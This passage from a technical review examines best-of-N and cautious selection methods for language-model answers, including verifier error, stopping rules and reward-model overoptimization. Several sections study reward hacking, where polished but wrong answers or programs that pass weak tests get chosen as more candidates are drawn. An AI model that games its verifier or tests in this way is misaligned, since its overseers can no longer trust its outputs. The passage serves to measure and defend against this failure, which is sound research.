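This bound doesn't depend on N, so drawing more candidates can't push quality below a fixed floor. Quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the floor, so the guarantee is weaker than the opening argument's conclusion. Best-of-N has no such floor. Even with the ideal N, its worst-case shortfall shrinks only like ε^(2/3), so cutting the verifier's error by a factor of 1,000 might cut the shortfall by only a factor of 100. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Huang and colleagues expect a well-tuned best-of-N to be nearly optimal too, so the cautious method's advantage there is that nobody has to find the right N.

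In tests on GSM8K with several small language models and OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased. Under InferenceTimePessimism with a tuned β, it kept rising or levelled off. The table gives results for one of these models, Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models and a budget of 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-N |
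|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +5.6 ± 0.9 | +4.1 ± 1.1 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.0 ± 0.9 | +12.1 ± 1.0 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +12.4 ± 0.9 | +13.1 ± 1.0 |

*Percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, relative to a single answer.*

With OASST, caution prevented a real loss, but the system then did about as well with 8,192 candidates as with one. With the two largest reward models, there was no loss to prevent, and caution did not improve results. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but kept N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, point out that the method struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Block co-wrote both papers.

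### Setting caution from the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that no single level of caution suits every query. Their method gives a candidate with score *r*, between 0 and 1, the weight

[1 + (α − 1)*r*/τ]^(1/(α − 1)),

and returns a candidate at random in proportion to these weights. As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-N. At α = 2, the weight rises in a straight line, as in InferenceTimePessimism. With τ at 0.1, a candidate that scores 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to win as one that scores 0 when α is near 1, 36 times as likely when α is 1.5, and 11 times as likely when α is 2.

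The system sets α for each query based on how closely the candidates' scores cluster near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues assume that the share of candidates within a distance *d* of the maximum is about *d*^(1/κ), and estimate κ from the highest √N scores. With κ = 2, about 10% of candidates score within 0.01 of the maximum, compared with about 0.01% when κ = 0.5. They set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across queries.

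They call a large κ a heavy tail, but it only means that many candidates score near the maximum. In Gui and colleagues' analysis, heavy tails in the verifier's *errors* make best-of-N fail, and κ can be large when those tails are light and small when they are heavy. On an easy query with an excellent verifier, many correct answers score near 1, so the method becomes needlessly cautious. If only a few polished but wrong answers score near 1, κ is small and the method selects aggressively, which makes those answers likely to be chosen. Because κ₀ is the median, half of all queries also get an α above 1.5, whether the verifier is good or bad.

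Best-of-Tails still did well in tests. Hsu and colleagues used three small language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with up to 1,024 candidates. As N grew, accuracy under best-of-N often fell, and accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the fall seen with best-of-N. These results show that a method between the two can work on these benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence that the shape of the scores can be used to tell when to be careful. Gui and colleagues used a different measure of how spread out the top scores were to predict where a smaller N would help, and its AUROC was 0.355, no better than guessing.

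Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can be misleading when scores form separate clusters, such as one of polished but wrong answers above one of correct answers.

### Caution about particular answers

Yu and colleagues object that InferenceTimePessimism treats all departures from the model's usual answers alike, including harmless ones. They instead lower the scores of individual candidates that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, then subtract a multiple of the network's error from each candidate's score. The error is larger on unusual answers. This resembles the useful kind of shrinkage because it corrects less reliable scores more.

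With Llama-3.2-3B and OASST on GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 was 81.1%. The penalty moved one wordy wrong answer from first to 996th of 1,000 candidates, probably because the answer ignored the required format. Some of the gain may therefore come from detecting bad formatting, which a much simpler check could do. On BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest benchmark, accuracy at 512 candidates fell to 1.7% with the reward model alone and was 11.0% with the penalty added. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1%.

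For questions with a definite final answer, the system can measure an answer's familiarity by counting how often it appears. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) discards every answer that makes up less than a set share of the candidates, then uses a reward model to choose among the rest. In the seating problem, a 10% threshold would keep both 96 and 72 and remove the rare answers that the reward model might score too highly. The reward model could then pick 72, which a majority vote over enough candidates would never pick.

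Di and colleagues prove that with a suitable threshold, Best-of-Majority's worst-case shortfall doesn't grow with N. The proof assumes a single correct answer and sets the threshold at three quarters of that answer's probability, which isn't available to the system. With Qwen3-4B and 500 candidates per problem on MATH-500, best-of-N got 83.6% right, a majority vote 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. Voting alone therefore gave most of the improvement over best-of-N. On competition problems from AIME, best-of-N tended to become less accurate as the number of candidates rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority's accuracy stayed roughly level from 200 candidates onward.

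### How much caution to use

All these methods replace the choice of N with the choice of a caution setting. The ideal β for InferenceTimePessimism is ε/√*C*, which depends on the verifier's error and on how rare good answers are. Both vary between queries. A poor guess does limited damage. If β is ten times too large or too small, the guaranteed upper bound on the shortfall is 3.7 times as large as with the ideal β. But estimating β for each query takes much the same information as estimating the best N, and a designer with labels could cap N instead, which Gui and colleagues found about as effective as a soft selection rule.

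Cautious selection also uses compute to generate candidates that it then discounts. With OASST, a designer who knew how unreliable the reward model was could have generated one answer instead of 8,192. InferenceTimePessimism can avoid some of this waste because its second step stops at the first candidate that passes. In the example with the cutoff at 0.35, that step takes 3.25 draws on average. Once the cutoff is known, the method is itself a stopping rule, but its chance of accepting a candidate rises gradually with the score, whereas Weitzman's rule has a sharp threshold.

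The greatest loss comes when the caution setting is meant for a worse verifier. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is correct, and the verifier scores it 1 and every other candidate 0. With β at 0.2, InferenceTimePessimism can make the correct answer only six times as likely as in a single draw, so it returns that answer 0.6% of the time even with unlimited candidates. Best-of-N would return it 63% of the time with 1,000 candidates and almost always with 10,000.

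## Whether hard queries get more samples where the verifier errs most

Adaptive budgets tend to give hard queries more candidates. A system that stops at the first acceptance finishes easy queries within a draw or two and spends most of its compute on the rest, and many allocation rules are designed to favour hard queries. But the verifier's precision, as shown earlier, is lower when few candidates are correct, so an accepted answer is also most likely to be wrong on these queries. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a precision of 0.93 on a query the model gets right 60% of the time, and 0.16 on one it gets right 2% of the time.

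*Odds Law* (2026) expresses this in terms of odds. If a share *p* of candidates are correct, the odds that a candidate is correct are *p*/(1 − *p*). When the verifier accepts a candidate, those odds are multiplied by the true accept rate divided by the false accept rate, which is 9 here. Odds of 3 to 2 become 27 to 2, while odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49. Drawing more candidates for the hard query changes neither its starting odds nor the multiplier.

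Whether this matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, continuing to sample does no harm, because more samples never make accept/reject sampling less likely to return a correct answer. But a wrong answer may be much worse than none if the user will run the code or act on the advice.

### The price of a false accept

Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong programs that pass the tests. They took 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model and simulated a system that tries up to K of them and returns the first to pass the original tests. The system scored 1 if that program also passed the extended tests. Otherwise it lost the assumed penalty, which was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Returning nothing scored 0, and generating programs did not reduce the score. They repeated this with 1,000 random orderings and averaged the score for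 each K.

At a penalty of 4, the best K was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. At a high enough penalty it was zero, so the best choice was not to attempt the tasks at all. Although each attempt was independent of the ones before, wrong programs made up a growing share of what the system returned on later attempts, because most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones left the pool within a few attempts, and wrong programs were more likely to pass on those that remained.

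When the penalty for a wrong program was low, the best K was much larger for the Code Llama and Command models, because their share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with K. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed. They give no evidence about which penalty fits a real application, although they expect it to be well above 1 for security-sensitive code.

A false accept can be hard to notice. One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to integers, but passed because the original tests contained only integers. Wrong programs that passed were less likely than correct ones to follow instructions about naming, comments and line length.

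A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Several of these models could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o's first program was right more often than their accepted ones. This came mostly from tasks with poor tests.

### Why the best number of attempts is finite

When the system knows a query's rates, each extra draw raises the chances of a correct answer and a wrong one in a fixed ratio, as shown earlier. Depending on the penalty for a false accept, either more draws always help or even the first is a mistake. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) describes the second case, in which more attempts raise the chance of a correct answer but lower the expected payoff, even with free compute. Neither case explains why the best number of draws would be three or five.

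The number of attempts should be limited when the system doesn't know whether a query is easy or hard, because each rejection is evidence that it is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this in an appendix, using values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.87 on 58% of tasks and 0.13 on the rest, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. If returning a correct program is worth 1, the best number of attempts is three when the penalty for returning a wrong one is 0.7, two when it is 1, and one when it is 2.

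The same result can be derived for the two queries at the start of this section, assuming that they are equally common and that a false accept costs as much as a success earns. The verifier rejects 42% of candidates for the easy query and 88.4% for the hard one. After *k* rejections, the precision of the next acceptance is therefore

(0.54 × 0.42^*k* + 0.018 × 0.884^*k*) / (0.58 × 0.42^*k* + 0.116 × 0.884^*k*).

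| Rejections so far | Chance that the query is hard | Precision of the next acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.43 |

With this penalty for wrong answers, an accepted answer is worth returning only if it is more likely right than wrong. The system should therefore stop after three rejections and abstain, returning no answer. The next table shows the results of stopping earlier or later.

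| Draws allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9% | 6.9% | 65.2% | 0.210 |
| 2 | 40.0% | 12.1% | 47.9% | 0.280 |
| 3 | 45.5% | 16.3% | 38.2% | 0.292 |
| 4 | 48.1% | 19.8% | 32.1% | 0.283 |
| 10 | 52.0% | 33.4% | 14.6% | 0.187 |
| No limit | 54.3% | 45.7% | 0% | 0.086 |

Removing the limit of three would give the user about 9 more correct answers per 100 queries but also 29 more wrong ones. A designer who looked only at the number of correct answers would see steady improvement.

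More generally, if the penalty for a false accept is L times the reward for a success, the system should return an accepted answer only if its chance of being correct exceeds L/(1 + L). This is a form of Chow's rejection rule, which *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) states in terms of a penalty for abstaining. In the example, the best limit is two draws when L is 2, one when L is 4 and none when L is 8. If L is below about 0.18, the system should keep sampling until the verifier accepts a candidate, because precision never falls below 0.16 however many candidates the verifier rejects.

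### How quickly failures become hard to fix

In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) studies the same selection effect with a perfect verifier. If half of all tasks have a 90% success rate and half have a 10% success rate, then hard tasks make up 90% of those that fail once, and the average success rate falls from 50% for all tasks to 18% for those that remain. In general, another failed attempt lowers the remaining tasks' average success rate *m* by *v*/(1 − *m*), where *v* is the variance of their success rates. Huang proves that if every attempt costs the same, each further attempt costs at least as much per extra success as the one before.

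Recorded agent runs show how steep this can be. Huang used four runs of one GPT-5-based coding agent on each of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The last column below adds a rough calculation of how precise a verifier would be at these success rates if it accepted 90% of correct candidates and 10% of incorrect ones.

| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks solved | Cost per extra success | Precision with an imperfect verifier |
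|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $0.70 | 93% |
| 2 | 16% | $3.02 | 63% |
| 3 | 7% | $6.96 | 41% |
| 4 | 5% | $10.14 | 31% |

If a wrong patch did as much harm as a correct one did good, this agent should stop after two attempts, even if the third were free. The dollar figures leave out the harm from wrong patches because they are based on a service that always detects correctly whether the agent has succeeded.

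### Whether verifiers are also worse on hard queries

So far we have assumed that the verifier's accept rates are the same on every query. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true of language-model judges in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, and measured a question's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On harder questions, the judges accepted a smaller share of the correct answers. Their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

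Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, which helps explain the pattern. On hard questions, 39.1% of the judgments that wrongly rejected a correct answer contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. A lower true accept rate also makes each acceptance weaker evidence. If that rate drops from 90% to 60% while the false accept rate stays at 10%, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 6 instead of 9, and precision on the hard query falls from 16% to 11%.

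Iyengar also found that judges' accuracy varies with difficulty, but in a different way. On GPQA, the true and false accept rates of a pool of eight judges had rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65 with task difficulty. A model that judges software patches was more lenient on easy issues, and the GPQA judges probably behaved similarly, accepting more right and wrong answers on easy questions. If a judge is stricter on hard questions, fewer wrong answers would pass, which would offset some of the loss in precision. A designer therefore needs both rates for hard queries, since an average over all queries can mislead in either direction. Allowing the rates to vary between software issues cut Iyengar's forecast error from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

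Reward models can fail almost completely on hard questions. Bae tested them on questions that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time, setting each reward model's threshold so that about 5% of wrong answers would pass. The system cycled through the unsolved questions, making an average of two attempts per question overall.

| Questions and reward model | Correct answers that pass | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
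|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen process reward model | 54% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| MATH-500, InternLM2 | 7% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| GPQA, ArmoRM | 5% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| GPQA, Qwen process reward model | 3% | 0.8% | 7.9% |

With a perfect verifier, the same number of attempts would have solved 25.6% of the MATH-500 questions and 23.3% of the GPQA questions. The Qwen model was useful on hard mathematics, but on the hard science questions in GPQA it was no more likely to pass correct answers than wrong ones. A designer therefore cannot assume that a verifier tested in one subject will work in another.

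*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for difficult, open-ended mathematics. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and their judgments were compared with human experts' verdicts. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had gotten right when solving. Checking may therefore be easier than solving, but this comparison doesn't establish that accepted answers are reliable. If only 20% of the steps on a problem are correct, a verifier that rejects every step is right 80% of the time without identifying any correct step.

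### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

Better models don't remove the conflict, because although they find fewer queries hard, their remaining errors are harder to detect. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while strong models often made one early mistake and reasoned consistently from it.

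HumanEval's tests also accept a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models. Across 17 models, Iyengar found a rank correlation of 0.97 between this share and the model's accuracy. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different quantity, the share of *accepted* programs that were wrong, which is higher for weak models.

A strong model's accepted answers can be more reliable than a weak model's on average but less reliable on the queries it finds hard, which get the most extra candidates. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs. If every correct program passes, 83% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. But if the tests accept wrong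 programs at the same rates on a task that each model solves only 10% of the time, the figures are 69% for the weak model and 27% for the strong one.

Recalibrating verifiers that give scores can remove much of this problem. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models that Iyengar examined passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. After the thresholds were adjusted so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 did. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust, so a designer would have to write better tests.

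### Consequences for the five views

Rules that divide compute by difficulty face the most direct conflict. A rule that aims for a 95% chance of at least one correct candidate would allow 149 draws for the query with a 2% solve rate. The verifier would almost certainly accept a candidate, and the accepted candidate would be wrong 84% of the time. Bae shows that when false accepts carry no penalty and the solve rates are known, a system should attempt the queries with the highest solve rates first, whatever the verifier's error rates are. Adding a penalty keeps that order but rules some queries out. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of incorrect ones, the cut-off is a solve rate of 10% at a penalty of 1 and 31% at a penalty of 4. A larger budget doesn't lower this cut-off, although it does make harder queries worth attempting under the marginal-gain rule without a penalty.

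Accurate information about difficulty is still valuable because the system can use it to decide which queries to skip. In the worked example, a system that recognised and skipped the hard queries would have an average payoff of 0.43, compared with 0.29 for one that gives up after three rejections.

Stopping rules based on scores need a condition for abandoning a query. Weitzman's rule does not use the number of failed candidates, which is some of the best evidence about the kind of query being sampled. A voting system could similarly treat a long run of split votes as evidence about the query and abstain instead of sampling until one answer wins, although this would not catch a wrong answer that most candidates share.

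The result also gives some support to calibrating one setting for all queries. The best rule in the example stops at the first acceptance, so the number of draws varies, but every query has the same limit of three. A designer could find that limit from labelled data by measuring payoff instead of accuracy. Most planners measure only success. Iyengar notes, for instance, that the re-planning policy described earlier ignores the risk that a false accept will end a task, and its test on CodeContests scored a wrong answer the same as no answer.

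The limit of three applies only to a system that returns the first accepted candidate. Suppose a more cautious system draws ten candidates for every query and returns an accepted one only if at least four pass. On average, 58% of candidates pass on the easy query and 12% on the hard one, so the count usually distinguishes the two. The system returns a correct answer 43% of the time and a wrong one 4% of the time, for a payoff of 0.39. However, it uses ten draws per query, while giving up after three rejections uses 2.1 on average. The count helps only if wrong answers rarely pass on hard queries. If a programming task has poor tests, most of the broken programs may pass, and the task will look easy.

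## How often extra candidates do harm, and whether a system can tell

Many of the earlier examples assumed a verifier with a fault at the top of its score range. How much a designer should do about such faults depends on how common they are in real verifiers and whether they matter at the budgets real systems use.

### Early curves from a simulated rater

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this harm. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used them to choose answers by best-of-N. As N grew, the large model's scores for the chosen answers first rose and then fell.

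One formula fitted all the curves. Let *d* be √(ln N − (N − 1)/N), the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-N's answers and the model's own. The gain in true quality over a single answer is then

*d*(α − β*d*),

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how fast the harm builds up. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000.

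Quality falls slowly after its peak because *d* grows very slowly with N. The formula implies that if quality peaks at 1,000 candidates, 91% of the peak gain remains at 60,000. More is lost when the peak comes early. With a peak at 16 candidates, only 37% of the gain remains at 1,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the role of data more closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater. In their simplified model, the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that training on M comparisons can raise average quality by at most

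σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2*p*M))),

where K is the KL divergence and *p* is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a given query. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so about 2*p*M of them are relevant, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 ln(2*p*M)) above average. For best-of-N, K is roughly ln N − 1, so the limit stops rising once N passes about 5*p*M. More data raises it slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%.

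These studies show that the quality of best-of-N outputs can start to fall as N grows, and that the reward model's training affects when this happens. They don't show how common the problem is, because each study trained all its reward models with one recipe and one simulated rater.

### Six failures in 65 pairings

Gui and colleagues looked for the problem in reward models that other groups had released. They used a public collection of answers written by four language models, with about 500 prompts per task and 32 answers per prompt. The five tasks were mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions, and MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. Thirteen reward models scored every answer, giving 65 pairings of reward model and task.

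In six of the pairings, all on MBPP+, the four highest-scoring candidates had a smaller share of correct answers than the full set of 32.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Best N | Accuracy lost from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
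| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Extra candidates do harm in six of 65 cases, all on code, where the six make up nearly half of the thirteen reward models. One of them is Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent this harm.

The ranking accuracies suggest that these six reward models have a cruder fault than the verifier in the polished-failure example, which ordered 99% of programs correctly and failed only at the very top. The six ranked programs about as well as guessing, or worse, over the whole range. Only Eurus met the strict definition of a rise followed by a fall. For four of the others, the best policy was to return a single random program without using the reward model.

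The top-ranked wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to run without syntax errors, include a description of the function, and come with a prose explanation. These are correlations, so they don't establish which features raised the reward models' scores.

A pairing can also be safe with one language model and unsafe with another. Among programs written by Llama 3 8B, the four that Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average. Among programs written by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were 12.7 points less accurate than average. The other five reward models in the table also helped with some language models and did harm with others. A designer who changes the language model should therefore repeat the check.

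Thirty-two candidates is a small budget, so Gui and colleagues also generated 256 answers per question on MATH-500 and GSM8K and scored them with four reward models. In the normal format, the largest fall across the eight combinations of dataset and reward model was 0.7 points, and they could not distinguish any of the falls from chance.

Changing a reward model's input can make accuracy fall as candidates are added. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model received only the answer, presented as if a user had written it, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256. With a placeholder in the question's position and the answer in its usual role, the fall shrank to 0.8 points, which could be chance. The missing question therefore wasn't enough to cause the failure, and the unusual format probably contributed. A designer could make the same mistake when connecting a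 reward model to a system.

### Why the conditions for decline look so common

Yano and colleagues reach a much more alarming figure. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. In 71% of the pairings, correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were more spread out. Under their Gaussian theory, best-of-N in these cases improves at first and eventually fails completely.

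The two results are compatible, and the difference in budget explains much of the gap. The 71% figure is for a hypothetical unlimited budget, while the 65 pairings stop at 32 candidates. A fault confined to the top fraction δ of ranks can change the outcome only if at least one of the N candidates falls in that fraction. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − δ)^N.

| Where the fault lies | N = 32 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
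|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 28% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Top 0.1% | 3% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Top 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% | 63% |

*Chance that at least one candidate comes from the faulty range.*

This probability limits the fault's effect on expected quality, as in the earlier bound from Gui and colleagues. The effect is tiny when N is far below 1/δ and close to its maximum when N is far above it. A verifier with a serious fault in its top 0.1% would pass a test with 32 candidates but fail badly in a system that draws 5,000.

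Testing more queries doesn't solve this problem. With 32 candidates per query, about 3% of the top-ranked answers come from the true top 0.1%, no matter how many queries the designer adds. The other 97% outweigh them in any average, and ranks within a group of 32 can't distinguish the two, so the designer needs more candidates per query to tell them apart.

Averaging accounts for another part of the gap. Yano and colleagues count individual problems, and accuracy can fall on some problems while improving overall. With Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the problems that they class as reward hacking fell from 15.8% at 32 candidates to 3.7% at 8,192. Across all problems, it rose from 32.6% to 37.3%. Average accuracy was also higher at 8,192 candidates than at 32 with the three other reward models for which they tabulate results. Results for single problems are fragile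 at 8,192 candidates because that many draws from a pool of 10,000 will include the highest-scoring answer more than half the time, so a single wrong answer with the top score can decide the result.

The Gaussian assumption also predicts decline too early. The earlier formula estimates N*, the number of candidates at which wrong answers catch up. For answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored by a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the published averages give an N* of about 13 on MATH and 18 on GSM8K. Yet average accuracy with that reward model, over the whole collection, rose from 31.5% at 32 candidates to 34.3% at 8,192. The formula gives later crossovers for some verifiers, such as Skywork's Llama-based reward model, for which N* is roughly a million on MATH.

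The formula can be too pessimistic, perhaps because the wrong answers' scores are not symmetric. On GSM8K, those scores had a longer tail below their average than above it with all six reward models. Terrible answers increase the standard deviation, but best-of-N never selects them. A formula that assumes a symmetric bell curve treats half of that extra spread as if it were at the top. In a test on MATH answers from another model, Pythia-12B, the wrong answers' scores passed as Gaussian on only 5% of problems with one reward model and 45% with another.

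A few dozen candidates probably don't often lower average accuracy when the verifier can rank answers to that kind of task. In the stored answer sets that Sarkar and Baichoo examined, 64 candidates never did much worse on average than a smaller number. Harm on individual queries is probably much more common with thousands of candidates, but the 71% is the share of cases that meet a theoretical condition, and accuracy may never decline in most of them at a practical budget.

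### Detecting the problem with labels

A designer with labelled answers can check directly whether the highest-scoring candidates are worse than average. Gui and colleagues did this on half of the prompts, comparing the four highest-scoring candidates with the average. If the top four were worse, they capped N at whichever of eight values, from 1 to 32, gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they kept N at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process, for 130 tests in all.

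In nine of the 130 tests, eight of them on code, the cap that did best on the first half clearly helped on the second. Comparing the top four with the average predicted these nine with an AUROC of 0.98. Ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97, and with so few positive cases the difference could easily be chance. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, reached only 0.36, because you can't distinguish the best answers from the most convincing mistakes by score alone.

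Ranking accuracy did well because the faulty reward models in this collection ranked answers poorly throughout the range. It would miss a verifier that ranks most answers well and fails only at the top. Gui and colleagues produced such verifiers in simulations but found none among the 65 pairings. A designer who has measured ranking accuracy can check the top candidates with the same labels, so there is little reason to skip that check.

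The caps raised accuracy about as much as soft selection did.

| | Cap on N | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 pairings | +0.85 points | +0.68 points |
| The six with a bad top end | +9.2 points | +9.2 points |

*Gain in accuracy on new prompts, relative to best-of-32.*

Soft selection here is soft best-of-N with all 32 candidates, applied to their ranks instead of their scores. The labelled half determines how much weight rank gets. Soft selection and capping N performed almost identically on the six faulty pairings, probably because the best N was 1 or 2 for all six, as the table of best budgets shows. The verifier has no effect when the cap is one, or when soft selection gives rank no weight. The experiment therefore shows the value of discovering that a verifier is useless for a task. It provides much less evidence about whether capping N works when accuracy peaks at, say, 40 candidates.

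This check used about 8,000 labelled answers per task in each half. That many labels are easy to get for programs with a full set of tests, but hard for essays or legal advice. The check also sets a single cap for a whole task, so it can't identify the queries on which extra candidates do harm.

### Detecting it from the scores alone

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that works query by query without labels. It assumes that the scores of correct and wrong answers form two groups.

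1. Draw at least 32 candidates and score them.
2. Fit two bell curves to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower group has the larger standard deviation, calculate N* from the two means and standard deviations.
4. Stop if the number of candidates has reached N*, and return the highest-scoring one. Otherwise draw another and repeat.

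N* is extremely sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. With means one unit apart, it is 7 for a difference of 0.5 and 259 for a difference of 0.3. A system can't estimate the difference that precisely from a few dozen scores. Suppose the true standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and the system has 16 scores from each group. Even if it knew which group each score belonged to, which in practice it must guess, its estimate of the difference would typically be off by about 0.3. The true N* is 7, but an estimated difference of 0.8 gives 2, and an estimated difference of 0.2 gives 270,000.

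The rule still did some good in tests. The table compares it with drawing all 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | All problems, without and with the rule | Hacking cases at N = 32 | Hacking cases at N = 8,192 | Hacking cases with the rule | Candidates saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 37.3%, 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4B | 37.5%, 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
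| Skywork, 8B | 39.5%, 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 34.3%, 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

*Accuracy of the returned answer. "Hacking cases" are the problems that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking.*

The rule mainly saved compute, cutting the number of candidates by a fifth to a third. Overall accuracy barely changed, apart from a small gain with the Allen Institute model and slight losses at some smaller budgets. On the hacking cases, the rule recovered only about 30 to 45% of what the system lost between 32 and 8,192 candidates, so it often stopped too late or not at all.

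Yano and colleagues also compared the new rule with the score-based stopping rules of Kalayci and colleagues at equal average budgets. With 64 candidates per problem, the methods were equally accurate. With 1,024, the new rule reached 33.9% accuracy and the older ones between 31.5% and 32.2%. Some of the older rules became slightly less accurate as their budget grew. This may be because widely spread scores raise the reservation value, so score-based rules sample longest on queries where the verifier's scores vary most. These can include the queries where wrong answers are most likely to be selected.

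The rule can do harm when wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones. If the correct answers' scores also have the larger standard deviation, accuracy falls at first and recovers with more candidates, but the rule may stop before the recovery. Yano and colleagues used the true labels to check for this pattern and found it in 1.4% of cases. They suggest stopping early only when the two mean scores are at least one unit apart, which reduces the harmful cases to 0.4% and keeps about four fifths of the cases where stopping should help.

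However, a guard of one unit is strict for the Allen Institute model and very weak for Skywork's Llama-based model, because the standard deviations of their scores for wrong answers on MATH were about 1.3 and 8.6. The percentages also assume that the fitted curves match the scores of correct and wrong answers. If a query has no correct candidates, the fit may only separate plausible mistakes from obvious ones.

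The rule also would not have helped with the six failures on code, because it never stops before 32 candidates and their best budgets were one or two. In four of the six, ranking accuracy was below 50%, which suggests that wrong programs tended to score higher than correct ones and that the groups would often have been swapped.

### A bar that rises with the search

Another approach is to check whether the best score so far is higher than luck would explain. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, tested this on an AI system that searches for trading strategies. A language model proposes a strategy, the system tests it on past market data, and the model uses the result to propose another. After a hundred attempts, the best strategy will look profitable even if all of them are worthless.

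The system therefore accepts a strategy only if its score exceeds a bar, *s* × K(N). Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores so far, and K(N) is roughly the highest value expected among N draws from a standard bell curve. K(N) is 1.57 for ten attempts and 2.53 for a hundred, so a strategy found on the hundredth attempt needs a much better score than one found on the tenth. The search stops when the bar has been at or above the best score for three attempts in a row.

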